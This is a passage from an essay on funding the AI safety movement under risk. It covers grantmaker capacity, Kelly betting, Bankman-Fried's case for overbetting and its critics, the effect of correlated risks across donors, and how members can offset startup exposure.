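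The bar is the minimum return at which Coefficient Giving will make a grant. If worthwhile projects fall below it, returns diminish, but the team leader gave no figure for the bar or for how far below it the projects fell. A rejected project may still be valuable, since the funder may be saving its money or its staff's time for something better.

Coefficient Giving offers one number. It says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety spending of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. The article lists four reasons:

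- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising work, such as that of certain conservative policy groups.
- Many organisations need a variety of donors. A European policy group benefits from European money, and some grantees limit Good Ventures to a minority of their budget, so that $1 from someone else can release about $1 more from Good Ventures.
- Independent funders may find good projects that Coefficient Giving has overlooked.
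- The field as a whole still has too little money for the size of the risk.

Only the last reason concerns the shape of the curve. The others depend on whose money it is, so they would hold even if every dollar from Good Ventures did as much good as the one before. The figure therefore cannot be converted into a relative risk aversion, but it does mean that donors cannot freely replace one another. If an outside donor loses her money on a failed bet, Good Ventures may be unable to replace it, and the loss may hurt the movement 2 to 5 times as much as if Good Ventures had lost the same amount. Coefficient Giving published the estimate in October 2025, while it was trying to attract donors, and did not show the calculation.

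### How much new money the field can absorb

Forecasts of how much money the field can absorb have quickly become outdated. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff would be busy helping to create new organisations. Later that year, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that it had committed $352 million in August to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving had made decisions faster, made much larger grants, and urged existing grantees to plan for bigger budgets.

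Some of that money goes on computing power, which an organisation can buy without hiring anyone. Some goes on higher salaries, which add to the field's work if they attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere. If funders are just competing for the same researchers, they pay more for the same work. Commitments made in 2026 therefore show that the field can take the money, but how much good it did can be judged only from later results. Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main constraint and expected to turn down many good proposals.

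People who own shares in AI companies may donate much more money in the future. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy*, relayed an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving, but was not confident in it because of how earlier pledges turned out. Most of the money would probably go to causes other than AI safety.

In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) tries to isolate AI safety's share with a scenario that counts only the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. In the central case, the money available for AI safety each year rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028 and cannot use the full annual amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has piled up.

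Chuzeville presented this as assumptions to criticise, not a forecast, and his estimate of how much money the field can use already looks too low. He put the field's 2025 funding at $220 million, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year to a somewhat broader range of work. It also expected to commit more in 2026 than he thought the whole field could use in 2028. These comparisons are rough because commitments can cover several years of spending. It is also uncertain when the new money will arrive, since that depends on when the founders and the foundation can turn their shares into cash.

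Experience in other fields is more encouraging. Fortune (2026) pointed to MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion to existing charities since 2019, mostly in large gifts with no conditions. In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90% of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances and larger programmes. But recipients have little reason to complain about a large gift, and Scott spread her money across many long-established fields. AI safety is a young field, and it might have to absorb its money within a few years if transformative AI arrives soon.

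This evidence doesn't establish a value for relative risk aversion in AI safety. The shortage of grantmakers and founders suggests that returns diminish steeply if spending jumps within a single year. Over several years, organisations can hire and train people, so returns probably diminish more slowly. The usual assumption of 1 simplifies calculation, but no measurement supports it over 0.5 or 2.

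### A dollar now and a dollar in 2028

The expected inflow makes a donation today more valuable relative to one in 2028, unless the field's capacity grows as fast as its money. Capacity means the supply of good projects and people to run them. If spending quadruples by 2028 while capacity doubles, each project has twice as much money, and an extra dollar is worth less. If the inflow never comes and spending stays flat while capacity doubles, each project has half as much money, and an extra dollar is worth more. The table shows the value of a dollar in 2028 relative to $1 today, assuming an 80% chance that the inflow arrives.

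| Relative risk aversion | Inflow arrives | Inflow fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | $0.77 | $1.30 | $0.88 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $0.13 | $8.00 | $1.70 |

At a relative risk aversion of 1 or less, donors should spend sooner. At 3, they should hold some money in reserve. The inflow of funding will probably make that reserve almost worthless, but it would be very valuable if the inflow failed. Trammell recommended such a reserve, arguing that the movement needs guaranteed funding in case markets crash and other donors do not appear.

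The calculation leaves out how today's spending affects future capacity. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason to expand now, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. A donation that trains a grantmaker in 2026 can improve the use of tens of millions of dollars in 2028. If the inflow fails, though, the same donation will have helped to build a field that donors cannot sustain, and the cost of laying people off will offset part of the gain.

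Large funders also adjust their spending when they expect new donors. When Coefficient Giving triples its spending for this reason, it uses up some of the best opportunities today and creates more for later, which narrows the gap between how much a dollar achieves now and later. Small donors therefore gain most from giving early to work that large funders can't or won't fund.

A donor who keeps a reserve needs assets that hold their value when AI shares fall. Ordinary bond funds may not be safe enough. As Simon_M pointed out, US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% in 2022, when stocks also fell, so cash or very short-term government debt are better places for the reserve.

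## Kelly betting and the question of whose bankroll is at stake

A reserve protects the AI safety movement against a bad year, but it does not determine how much to stake on a favourable bet. Gamblers' standard answer is the Kelly bet, the fraction of a bankroll to stake for the highest long-run growth. Some altruists have argued that people who plan to give their money away should stake far more. Whether they are right depends mostly on whose money counts as the bankroll.

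### How to derive the Kelly bet

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the rule while studying noisy communication lines. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. The wire sometimes garbles a result, so he wins each bet with probability p.

If he stakes a fraction s of his money every time, a win multiplies his bankroll by 1 + s and a loss multiplies it by 1 − s. Over many bets he wins a share p of them, so the logarithm of his bankroll grows per bet by

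G = p × ln(1 + s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s).

G is highest where a slightly larger stake would neither raise nor lower it, which means that

p / (1 + s) = (1 − p) / (1 − s).

Solving for s gives a stake of 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of his bankroll, and the bankroll then grows by about 2% per bet. With a 51% chance, he should stake 2%, and it grows by about 0.02% per bet. At 50% or less, he should stake nothing.

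The table shows what different stakes do to $100 over ten tosses of a coin that wins 60% of the time.

| Stake on each toss | Long-run growth per toss | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $122 | $116 | 0.2% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | $148 | $122 | 5% |
| 40% | −0.2% | $216 | $98 | 37% |
| 100% | Certain ruin | $619 | $0 | 99.4% |

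Staking everything gives by far the highest average, because it multiplies the average by 1.2 at every toss. But all of that average comes from the 1 in 165 chance of winning ten times in a row and ending with $102,400. With a 51% coin, staking everything ten times gives an average of $122 and a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left.

Staking twice the Kelly amount reduces growth to zero, and a gambler can do this by mistake. If he thinks his coin wins 60% of the time but it actually wins 55%, he stakes 20% of his bankroll when he should stake 10%. *Optimal Betting* (2025) cites a proof that investors who estimate the Kelly stake from past returns will, under standard assumptions, tend to set it too high. Cautious gamblers therefore often stake half the Kelly amount, which keeps three quarters of the growth.

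### Bankman-Fried's case for betting more

On 10 December 2020, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, posted a Twitter thread, *Better is Bigger*. Haghani and White (2022), two investment managers, reproduced the main passages in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*. Bankman-Fried imagined someone with $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly bet is a fraction p − (1 − p)/b of the bankroll, where p is the probability of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked on a win. Here it is about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake more like $50,000, because "my utility function isn't really logarithmic. It's closer to linear."

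His example makes overbetting look safer than it usually is. The prize is so large that a gambler who staked half his bankroll every round, about five times the Kelly stake, would still grow it by about 26% a round in the long run, compared with 81% at the Kelly stake. With a 60% coin at even money, five times the Kelly stake is the whole bankroll, so a single loss would wipe the gambler out.

Bankman-Fried's reason was that malaria, climate change and the other problems he cared about would cost trillions of dollars to solve. If a donor with wealth W maximises the average of log(W + $1 trillion), he wrote, she behaves almost as if she were maximising the average of W. The mathematics is correct, and it is a version of the portfolio argument in which the $1 trillion is the rest of the pool. But returns diminish with the money already devoted to a problem, which is far less than the cost of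 solving it. The mistake matters a great deal for a donor with billions, but hardly at all for a donor with $1 million, because $1 million is small compared with either figure.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, apparently held the same view. The source is a Tumblr blog, worldoptimization, which Gawker's *Are These Caroline Ellison's Tumblrs?* called only rumoured to be hers. The blogger wrote that most people avoid double-or-nothing bets because they care about something like the logarithm of their wealth, but that "this blog endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage" (investing with borrowed money). The blogger presumably meant a coin weighted in the bettor's favour, since a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer a fair toss to keeping the money.

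Ellison later testified at Bankman-Fried's fraud trial that he would accept losing $10 million on tails for the chance of winning more than $10 million on heads (Michigan Public, 2023). That bet alone is not necessarily reckless. If heads paid $11 million, the Kelly stake would be 4.5% of the bankroll, so anyone with more than $220 million could take the bet without exceeding it. The danger was in applying the same attitude to much larger stakes, as Ellison said he did in running his companies.

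Bankman-Fried gave students similar advice. Vipul Naik's *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* includes a transcript of a talk he gave to effective altruists at Stanford. He told them that anyone with more than a 30% chance of reaching their target was almost certainly not being ambitious enough, and that the median amount they ended up donating should probably be about zero. For a student with a small stake and an independent venture, this is the portfolio argument. He went further in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer suggested that it would be "not so crazy" for an altruist to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, and Bankman-Fried agreed that altruists should be much more open to such gambles. That bet has no expected profit, so the Kelly stake is zero however large the pool.

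### Samuelson's objection and the long run

Bankman-Fried treated the Kelly rule as advice for people with logarithmic utility. The economist Paul Samuelson took the same view and argued against the rule for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he showed that for someone whose relative risk aversion is constant but not 1, the Kelly stake is wrong however many bets remain, and does not become a good approximation as their number grows.

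Samuelson illustrated the point in letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor who favoured Kelly betting. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three investors who divide their money between cash and a stock. In each period the stock is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price.

| Investor | Relative risk aversion | Best share in the stock | Average gain per period | Long-run growth per period |
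|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.5 | 100% | 113% | 0% |
| Dick | 1 | 50% | 56% | 25% |
| Harriet | 2 | 22% | 25% | 18% |

Dick uses the Kelly strategy. Tom's wealth typically doesn't grow, because one good period and one bad one cancel out, but he values the small chance of a long lucky run enough to prefer his own strategy. Harriet gives up growth for safety. Neither would prefer Dick's strategy, even over a thousand periods.

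Kelly's defenders reply that Dick will almost certainly end up richer than both. Kelly had already proved that in an endless series of bets, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will eventually get ahead of one who always stakes any other fraction, and stay ahead. Samuelson conceded in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011) that the Kelly bettor will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he did not think this was a reason to change his own bets.

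*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* makes the reply more precise. It argues that Samuelson's counterexamples get most of their average utility from outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero as the number of bets grows. An investor who follows his advice will therefore almost surely end up with less utility, by her own measure, than if she had bet Kelly. But the paper grants that economic life is often too short for this to matter.

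The blogger Sarah Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, used the long-run argument against Bankman-Fried. She wrote that he had mistaken the rule's logarithm for an assumption about what people value, when it appears because repeated bets multiply a bankroll and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. She also argued that staking more than Kelly recommends pays off only in scenarios with zero probability, but a reader pointed out that such scenarios could not affect an average. After any finite number of tosses, an unbroken run of wins has a small but positive probability, and the prize is large enough to make up for how unlikely it is. Constantin also exaggerated the danger of staking somewhat more than Kelly recommends. Staking 30% of a bankroll on a coin that wins 60% of the time exceeds the Kelly stake, but the bankroll still grows by 1.5% per toss.

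In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Abram Demski explained why repetition alone does not justify Kelly betting. If tosses are independent, the average final bankroll is the product of the average returns from each toss. Someone who cares only about average wealth should therefore stake everything every time, whether there is one toss or a hundred. Demski considered several other defences of Kelly and found most of them weak. Kelly gives the best median result, but judging by the median alone ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. It also beats any rival strategy at least half the time, which might matter to people who enjoy being richer than their friends but should not matter to altruists who share a goal. He still thought Kelly a decent rule of thumb because people's utility from their own money seems to be roughly logarithmic, but that reason does not carry over to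 donations.

Kelly betting can also take many bets to become reliably profitable. With a 60% coin, a Kelly bettor needs about 260 tosses for a 95% chance of being ahead, and with a 51% coin she needs about 27,000. Ziemba describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked, in which $1,000 typically grew to about $17,000 under Kelly betting. In 13% of the trials the gambler made no profit, and in the worst trial the $1,000 shrank to $18.

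A founder can start only a few companies in a career, and a foundation makes few bets that could halve its endowment. With so few bets, growth theorems are little help in deciding how much to risk, and Samuelson is right that the answer has to come from how fast returns diminish. Kelly had accepted this for games that end, writing that if the gambler quits after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how much being broke matters to him compared with having a fortune.

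For a movement with constant relative risk aversion γ, the best stake on a slightly favourable coin is close to (2p − 1)/γ of the bankroll, where p is the chance of winning. With a 51% coin, that is about 5% if γ is 0.38, 2% if γ is 1 (the Kelly stake), and 1% if γ is 2.

### How many bets remain

Even someone who values every dollar equally may want to make small bets, as a thought experiment shows. In *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, all 1,024 residents of Exampleville have a deadly parasite, and a pharmacist will cure one of them, chosen at random, for each gold coin. You have one coin, and the pharmacist also lets you bet double or nothing as often as you like, with a 51% chance of winning each time. If you spend your coin at once, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. If you keep doubling until you have 1,024 coins or none, each has a 1 in 840 chance. The post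 concluded that staking everything makes sense here.

A commenter replied that a patient player could do far better by choosing the size of each stake. If coins are infinitely divisible and the tosses are unlimited, Kelly betting saves the whole town with certainty. If the player must stake whole coins, she can stake one at a time until she has enough to follow Kelly, which gives her about a 1 in 26 chance of saving everyone. If each coin divides into 100 pieces, a similar strategy succeeds more than 94% of the time.

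Small stakes work better because they let the player keep betting. Her average profit is 2% of the amount staked on each toss, and so 2% of the total she stakes over the game. A player who always stakes everything is usually broke after a toss or two, and stakes an average of only 11 coins in total. A careful player who stakes a little at a time must stake an average of about 51,000 coins in total to turn one coin into 1,024 with certainty. She gains nothing from having more than 1,024 coins, so a strategy that occasionally wins a vast fortune has no advantage.

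Another commenter read the offer as a choice between staking everything and staking nothing, and in that case the post's answer is correct. It is also correct if the pharmacist allows only ten tosses, since staking everything then gives the highest average and is the only way to reach 1,024 coins. With 20 tosses, the best strategy lies between Kelly and staking everything. In *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, the essayist Gwern calculated the best play for a real experiment of this sort, in which people started with $25, a 60% coin, 300 tosses and a ceiling of $250. The players won $91 on average. A modified Kelly strategy would have won about $240, and exact calculation, which accounts for the remaining tosses and the ceiling, improved on Kelly by only $6.60.

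Whether a player can reinvest matters too. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but does not let him bet his winnings. This gambler should stake the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected value, because losing it does not shrink next week's stake. A researcher's time is often more like that dollar than like a bankroll. If she spends a year on a long shot that fails, she still has the next year, and she could not have saved the first one for a better opportunity. But when a donor loses money that could have been invested and staked again, every later bet is smaller.

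### The pool as the bankroll

The commenter who corrected the one-player Exampleville example applied the same correction to donations, where many donors fund the same cause. Once a person has decided to give money away, it belongs to the cause's bankroll, and she should measure her stake against that bankroll rather than her own. Suppose a donor stakes all her donation money on a 51% coin. Measured against her own funds, the stake is fifty times the Kelly limit. If those funds are 0.1% of the cause's pool, the stake is a twentieth of the limit for the pool.

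Kelly's formula for G still applies, with s now the fraction of the whole pool at stake. Suppose the pool holds $1 billion, relative risk aversion is 1, and the rest of the pool does not depend on the coin. The last column of the table gives the sure gain or loss that would affect the pool as much as the bet does.

| Who stakes everything on the same 51% coin | Share of the pool | Expected profit | Worth to the pool |
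|---|---|---|---|
| One donor with $1 million | 0.1% | $20,000 | $19,500 |
| Twenty such donors | 2% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Forty such donors | 4% | $800,000 | About zero |
| One donor with a third of the pool | 33% | $6.7 million | −$51 million |

Risk reduces the value of a single small donor's $20,000 expected profit by only $500, so she can act as if she were risk-neutral. If twenty donors each bet the same amount as she did on the same coin toss, together they reach the Kelly limit, and any further donor who bets on that toss leaves the pool worse off. Risk then costs the pool $200,000, compared with about $10,000 if each donor had bet on a separate toss.

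A donor who holds a third of the pool cannot ignore risk in this way. On a 51% coin she should stake no more than $20 million, or 6% of her fortune. She needs at least a 58.5% chance of winning to prefer staking her whole fortune to staking nothing. She needs a 67% chance to prefer staking it all to staking any smaller part, or 80% if relative risk aversion is 2. She can take more risk than someone who owns the entire bankroll, who should never stake everything on a coin that can lose, but her position is much closer to that person's than to the small donor's.

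Her best remedy is to split the money. If she divided the same $333 million equally among 100 independent 51% coins, the expected profit would still be $6.7 million and the cost of the risk would fall to about $0.6 million. A large donor can therefore fund a hundred risky projects whose failures are unrelated, even though she could not responsibly put the same sum into one of them. She can do this only if she can divide her fortune, but the founder of a company usually has most of hers in that company's shares.

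*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* similarly endorsed staking everything on a 51% coin for most donors, provided that a loss would not harm other people, but not for the largest donors and organisations. However, a donor who keeps winning such bets becomes a large donor. Suppose the donor with $1 million stakes everything on a series of 51% coins while the rest of the pool stays the same. Her first five tosses are within the Kelly limit. If she wins them all, she has $32 million, or 3% of the pool, and should stake at most $21 million on the sixth. After ten wins she owns half of the pool, and staking everything again would risk half of the cause's money for a 2% edge.

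FTX had taken Bankman-Fried's wealth from around $1 million to $20 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of its 2022 interview with him, which Naik quotes. With $1 million, he could stake everything on a coin flip with a 51% chance of winning and stay within the Kelly limit for any cause with at least $50 million behind it. To do the same with $20 billion, he would have needed a pool of $1 trillion, the figure he had used in his thread.

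## What happens when every member relies on the others to diversify

In a pool of $1 billion, one donor with $1 million can bet it all on a coin with a 51% chance of winning and barely change the pool's risk. If forty such donors bet on the same coin flip, their combined bet is worth nothing to the pool, even though each donor judged her own stake correctly. Inferring that what is true of each part must be true of the whole is called the fallacy of composition. An example is concluding that everyone at a football match would see better by standing because any one spectator would.

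Each member of the AI safety movement has a small stake, and if she alone gambles and loses, the rest of the movement's money will still be there. The portfolio argument treats the other members' money as fixed, but it gives them the same reason to gamble. If they all follow it, they cannot count on the rest of the money being there when they lose.

Relying on other members to diversify does no harm if everyone's bets are independent. According to Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, risk aversion matters less when a charity has many possible funders, since the law of large numbers makes it likely that at least a few of them will become rich. Under that law, the average of many independent results tends to be close to the expected result, but this need not hold when the results depend on the same event.

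Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, argued that a group of altruists can donate more if its members take risks. Ten altruists could each earn $100,000 in a software job and donate a tenth, for a total of $100,000. If all ten launch startups instead, nine earn $50,000 each and the other earns $550,000. Eight of the nine still donate a tenth, one donates nothing, and the winner donates half. The group earns as much as before but donates $315,000.

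The example assumes that exactly one startup succeeds. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance, there is a 35% chance that none succeeds, in which case donations total about $44,000. If all ten depend on the same market, the chance that none succeeds is 90%. A reader pointed out that an altruist who kept the software job and donated 32% of her salary would give slightly more on average without gambling.

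### The limit to diversification

Suppose N members each invest an equal share of the pool in a bet with variance σ², and the correlation between any two bets is ρ. The variance of the average result is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by N²:

var(average) = σ²/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρσ².

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². If the correlation is positive, adding members therefore can't reduce the variance below ρσ². The table shows how many independent bets would carry the same risk.

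| Correlation between any two bets | 10 members | 1,000 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice when comparing two founders, but it makes a group of a thousand as risky as 91 independent founders. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten members provide most of the diversification that all thousand would. The true correlation is hard to know in advance, since members with similar beliefs about AI tend to choose similar bets and correlations can rise in a crisis.

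### A thousand donors and a 60% coin

Suppose 1,000 donors have $1 million each, and each bets it all on a double-or-nothing coin toss with a 60% chance of winning. The pool averages $1.2 billion after the bets, whether the donors toss separate coins or share one. For a correlation of 0.3, each donor's result copies a shared coin 55% of the time and otherwise comes from her own coin. The last two columns assume a relative risk aversion of 1. "Worth" is the certain sum that would do as much good as the gamble.

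| Coins | Standard deviation | Typical result | Worth if all donors bet | Best share of the pool to bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $31 million | $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion | Nearly all |
| Correlation 0.3 | $540 million | 60% chance of about $1.64 billion, 40% of about $0.54 billion | $1.05 billion | 69% |
| One shared coin | $980 million | 60% chance of $2 billion, 40% of nothing | Nothing | 20% |

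With separate coins, the portfolio argument is right for the group as well as for each member. At a correlation of 0.3, the gamble is still worth slightly more than the $1 billion the donors started with, though they would do better to bet only 69% of their money. If relative risk aversion is 2, the same gamble is worth about $906 million, so betting nothing would be better than betting everything. With one shared coin, they have a 40% chance of losing the whole pool.

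If the donors play ten rounds, pooling their money and dividing it equally after each one, the average final pool is $6.2 billion however correlated their coins are. With separate coins, the pool ends close to that figure, with a standard deviation of about $500 million. At a correlation of 0.3, the median is only $1.7 billion, and there is a 37% chance of ending with less than the original $1 billion. With one shared coin, the donors have a 1 in 165 chance of ending with $1.024 trillion and otherwise end with nothing.

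Real donors rarely combine their money after each bet. If the 1,000 donors toss separate coins and each keeps her own winnings, about six of them have any money left after ten rounds, and each of the six has $1.024 billion. The average total is still $6.2 billion, but the standard deviation is $2.5 billion, five times as large as when they combine their money after each round, and there is a 1 in 430 chance that nobody has anything. An eleventh round would put about a sixth of the total on each coin. Independent bets make the donors' combined money less diversified over time unless the winners share what they win.

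Sharing also affects who decides how to spend the money. A commenter on Charity Entrepreneurship's example worried that high-risk careers would leave one lucky founder to make most of the donation decisions, and that the founder could not give each dollar as much thought as ten donors would. The commenter suggested that the group agree in advance on a charity, a fund or a collective way of deciding.

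### Adding bets and dividing a stake

Some people expect the law of large numbers to make any good bet safe if they repeat it often enough. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they did not. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

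Samuelson's colleague was right that he would almost certainly come out ahead over a hundred tosses, since the chance of losing money was less than 1 in 2,000. But Samuelson pointed out that the largest possible loss would rise from $100 to $10,000. He proved that if someone would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to, he should refuse the series too. When only one toss remains, he faces a single bet and would refuse it. The toss before it is then effectively the last, so he would refuse that one as well, and so on back to the first.

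The theorem's condition is demanding. A person with logarithmic utility turns down the single bet only if she has less than $200, so she might reasonably accept a long series that is likely to make her richer. Samuelson allowed for such cases in a footnote, and Ross (1999) later showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with maximising expected utility. But a movement with a relative risk aversion of 1 would refuse to stake its whole pool on one 60% coin, however large the pool was. The theorem therefore applies to the shared coin, and ten rounds are no more acceptable than one.

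Samuelson thought his colleague really wanted to divide the risk, and should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

| Bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| 100 bets of $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| 100 bets of $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 |

A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. Each of its owners becomes safer only if the number of owners doubles too, so that each has a smaller share in more ships. A new member who brings her own money and her own independent venture to the AI safety movement is like a new owner who brings another ship. A founder who stakes borrowed money, or whose failure would cost other members money, adds risk to the pool without adding anyone to share it, even if her venture is independent of everyone else's.

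### Individual and shared risks in evolution

Biologists and economists have found a similar rule in natural selection. Suppose each animal in a species has a 50% chance of leaving 4 offspring on average and a 50% chance of leaving 0.25. If the animals' outcomes are independent, a large population grows by a factor of 2.125, the arithmetic mean, each generation, and about 3.5 million-fold in twenty generations. If the weather determines the same outcome for the whole generation, the population quadruples in good years and falls to a quarter in bad ones. Its typical growth factor per generation is then the geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, which is 1, so after twenty generations it is typically no larger than when it started.

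The economist Arthur Robson concluded that evolution should make animals less averse to individual risks than to shared ones. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), he called the averaging out of individual risks across a large population "automatic biological insurance", which fails when everyone has the same luck. Reproduction also spreads the gains, because a lucky animal's offspring disperse and face separate risks, whereas a lucky donor's billion dollars stays with one person unless donors arrange to share it.

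McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculated how much worse a shared risk is. If a disaster kills a fraction p of the animals that carry a gene, its long-run effect on the gene's growth equals that of separate deaths at the same average rate, multiplied by

−ln(1 − p) / p.

The factor is about 1.5 for a disaster that kills 60% and about 2.6 for one that kills 90%. The same factors apply to money at a relative risk aversion of 1, so an occasional crash that destroys 60% of every donor's wealth is as harmful as steady, separate losses that cost donors about 1.5 times as much on average.

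McNamara and his colleagues then imagined a population whose members must travel by car or by plane. Each car traveller has a separate risk of dying, while a plane crash kills everyone who flew that day. If flying is half as dangerous as driving, natural selection favours a population in which half the members fly and half drive. Each driver takes twice the risk she would have faced by flying, but some carriers of the gene are sure to be alive after a plane crash.

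Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, found the same benefit from variety. In one of their examples, animals choose between one offspring for certain and a gamble that gives all who take it either 4 or 0.25. The population's typical growth factor is 1 whether they all play safe or all gamble. If half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, and its typical growth factor is 1.25. This is the strategy of Samuelson's investor Dick, who kept half his money in a stock with the same odds, but no animal has to divide its own stake.

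The animals can diversify without knowing what the others are choosing. In simulations, a population whose members' relative risk aversion was spread evenly between 0 and 2 achieved 99.85% of the best possible growth rate, because the bolder members gambled and the more cautious ones did not. A movement with a similar mix of temperaments might diversify shared risks fairly well without any plan. Advice that persuades every member of the movement to be risk-neutral would remove that protection.

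The biological result has exceptions. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) models a population that reproduces continuously. If shared luck only speeds up or slows down its growth, and age doesn't affect births or deaths, the population grows at the average of the fast and slow rates and loses nothing from the variation. *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that the difference between individual and shared risk usually returns once age matters, though some shared risks then increase growth. An all-or-nothing bet resembles a sudden disaster more than a period of slow growth, so these exceptions do little to justify it.

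*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that the comparison with money is exact only when relative risk aversion is 1. A movement should accept more shared risk than would be optimal for a gene if its relative risk aversion is 0.5, and less if it is 2.

People seem to dislike shared risk, but only slightly. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe an experiment in which each participant chose how many of 50 boxes to stack before a laser fired at a random height. She earned money for every box if the laser missed her stack, and nothing if it hit. Participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average when they played alone, and somewhat fewer when the same laser also determined the earnings of 30 other people. The extra caution appeared even when a participant's choice affected only her own pay, and disappeared when she tended to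 win as the others lost. The change was about as large as the usual difference in risk-taking between men and women, which is far too small to stop a group from betting too much on a single shared risk.

### Choosing a rule for the whole group

The portfolio argument can avoid the fallacy of composition if each member asks what everyone in her position should do. Return to the 1,000 donors and their shared 60% coin, and suppose that k of them have already staked their money. If one more joins, the pool gains $1 million in the 60% case, when it holds (1,000 + k) million dollars, and loses $1 million in the 40% case, when it holds (1,000 − k) million. At a relative risk aversion of 1, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the size of the pool, so her bet helps if

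0.6 / (1,000 + k) > 0.4 / (1,000 − k).

This holds until k reaches 200, when the donors who bet have together staked 20% of the pool, which is the Kelly limit. The first 200 donors should therefore bet and the other 800 should keep their money, though all of them have the same aims, wealth and odds.

Donors who cannot see one another's choices can get the same result if each stakes 20% of her own money. When a stake is hard to divide, as a career is, each member can instead draw lots with a one-in-five chance of taking the gamble. If 1,000 members do this, about 200 will take it, give or take 13. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about animals, whose behaviour must be partly random for some of them to survive shared shocks.

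Such a rule requires members to agree on which bets depend on the same outcome. Ten founders of AI companies may each think their product is unique, while an outsider sees ten bets on continued demand for AI. If each founder treats her bet as independent, all ten will stake everything.

### Offsetting the risk of startups

Another solution is for some members to take the risk while others balance it. Because founders raise the whole pool's exposure to the stock market, Trammell advised members without startups to invest more cautiously.

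He illustrated the point with a cause whose best portfolio would be 60% stocks and 40% bonds if nothing else were available. Suppose startups rise and fall with the market twice as much as ordinary stocks, and are expected to return twice as much above bonds. Once the startups' idiosyncratic risks average out, a pool with 30% in startups and 70% in bonds behaves like the original 60/40 mix. Because founders are also paid for bearing those idiosyncratic risks, startups should return more than twice as much above bonds as ordinary stocks. The best mix therefore has somewhat more than 30% in startups, and everyone without a startup should hold only bonds.

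The right amount of offsetting depends on how much money the founders have. Suppose the pool is $1 billion and the target is the same market exposure as $600 million in stocks.

| Founders' startups | Equivalent in stocks | What the other members should hold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | $400 million in stocks, $500 million in bonds |
| $300 million | $600 million | $700 million in bonds |
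| $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million in bonds, plus a $400 million bet against the stock market |

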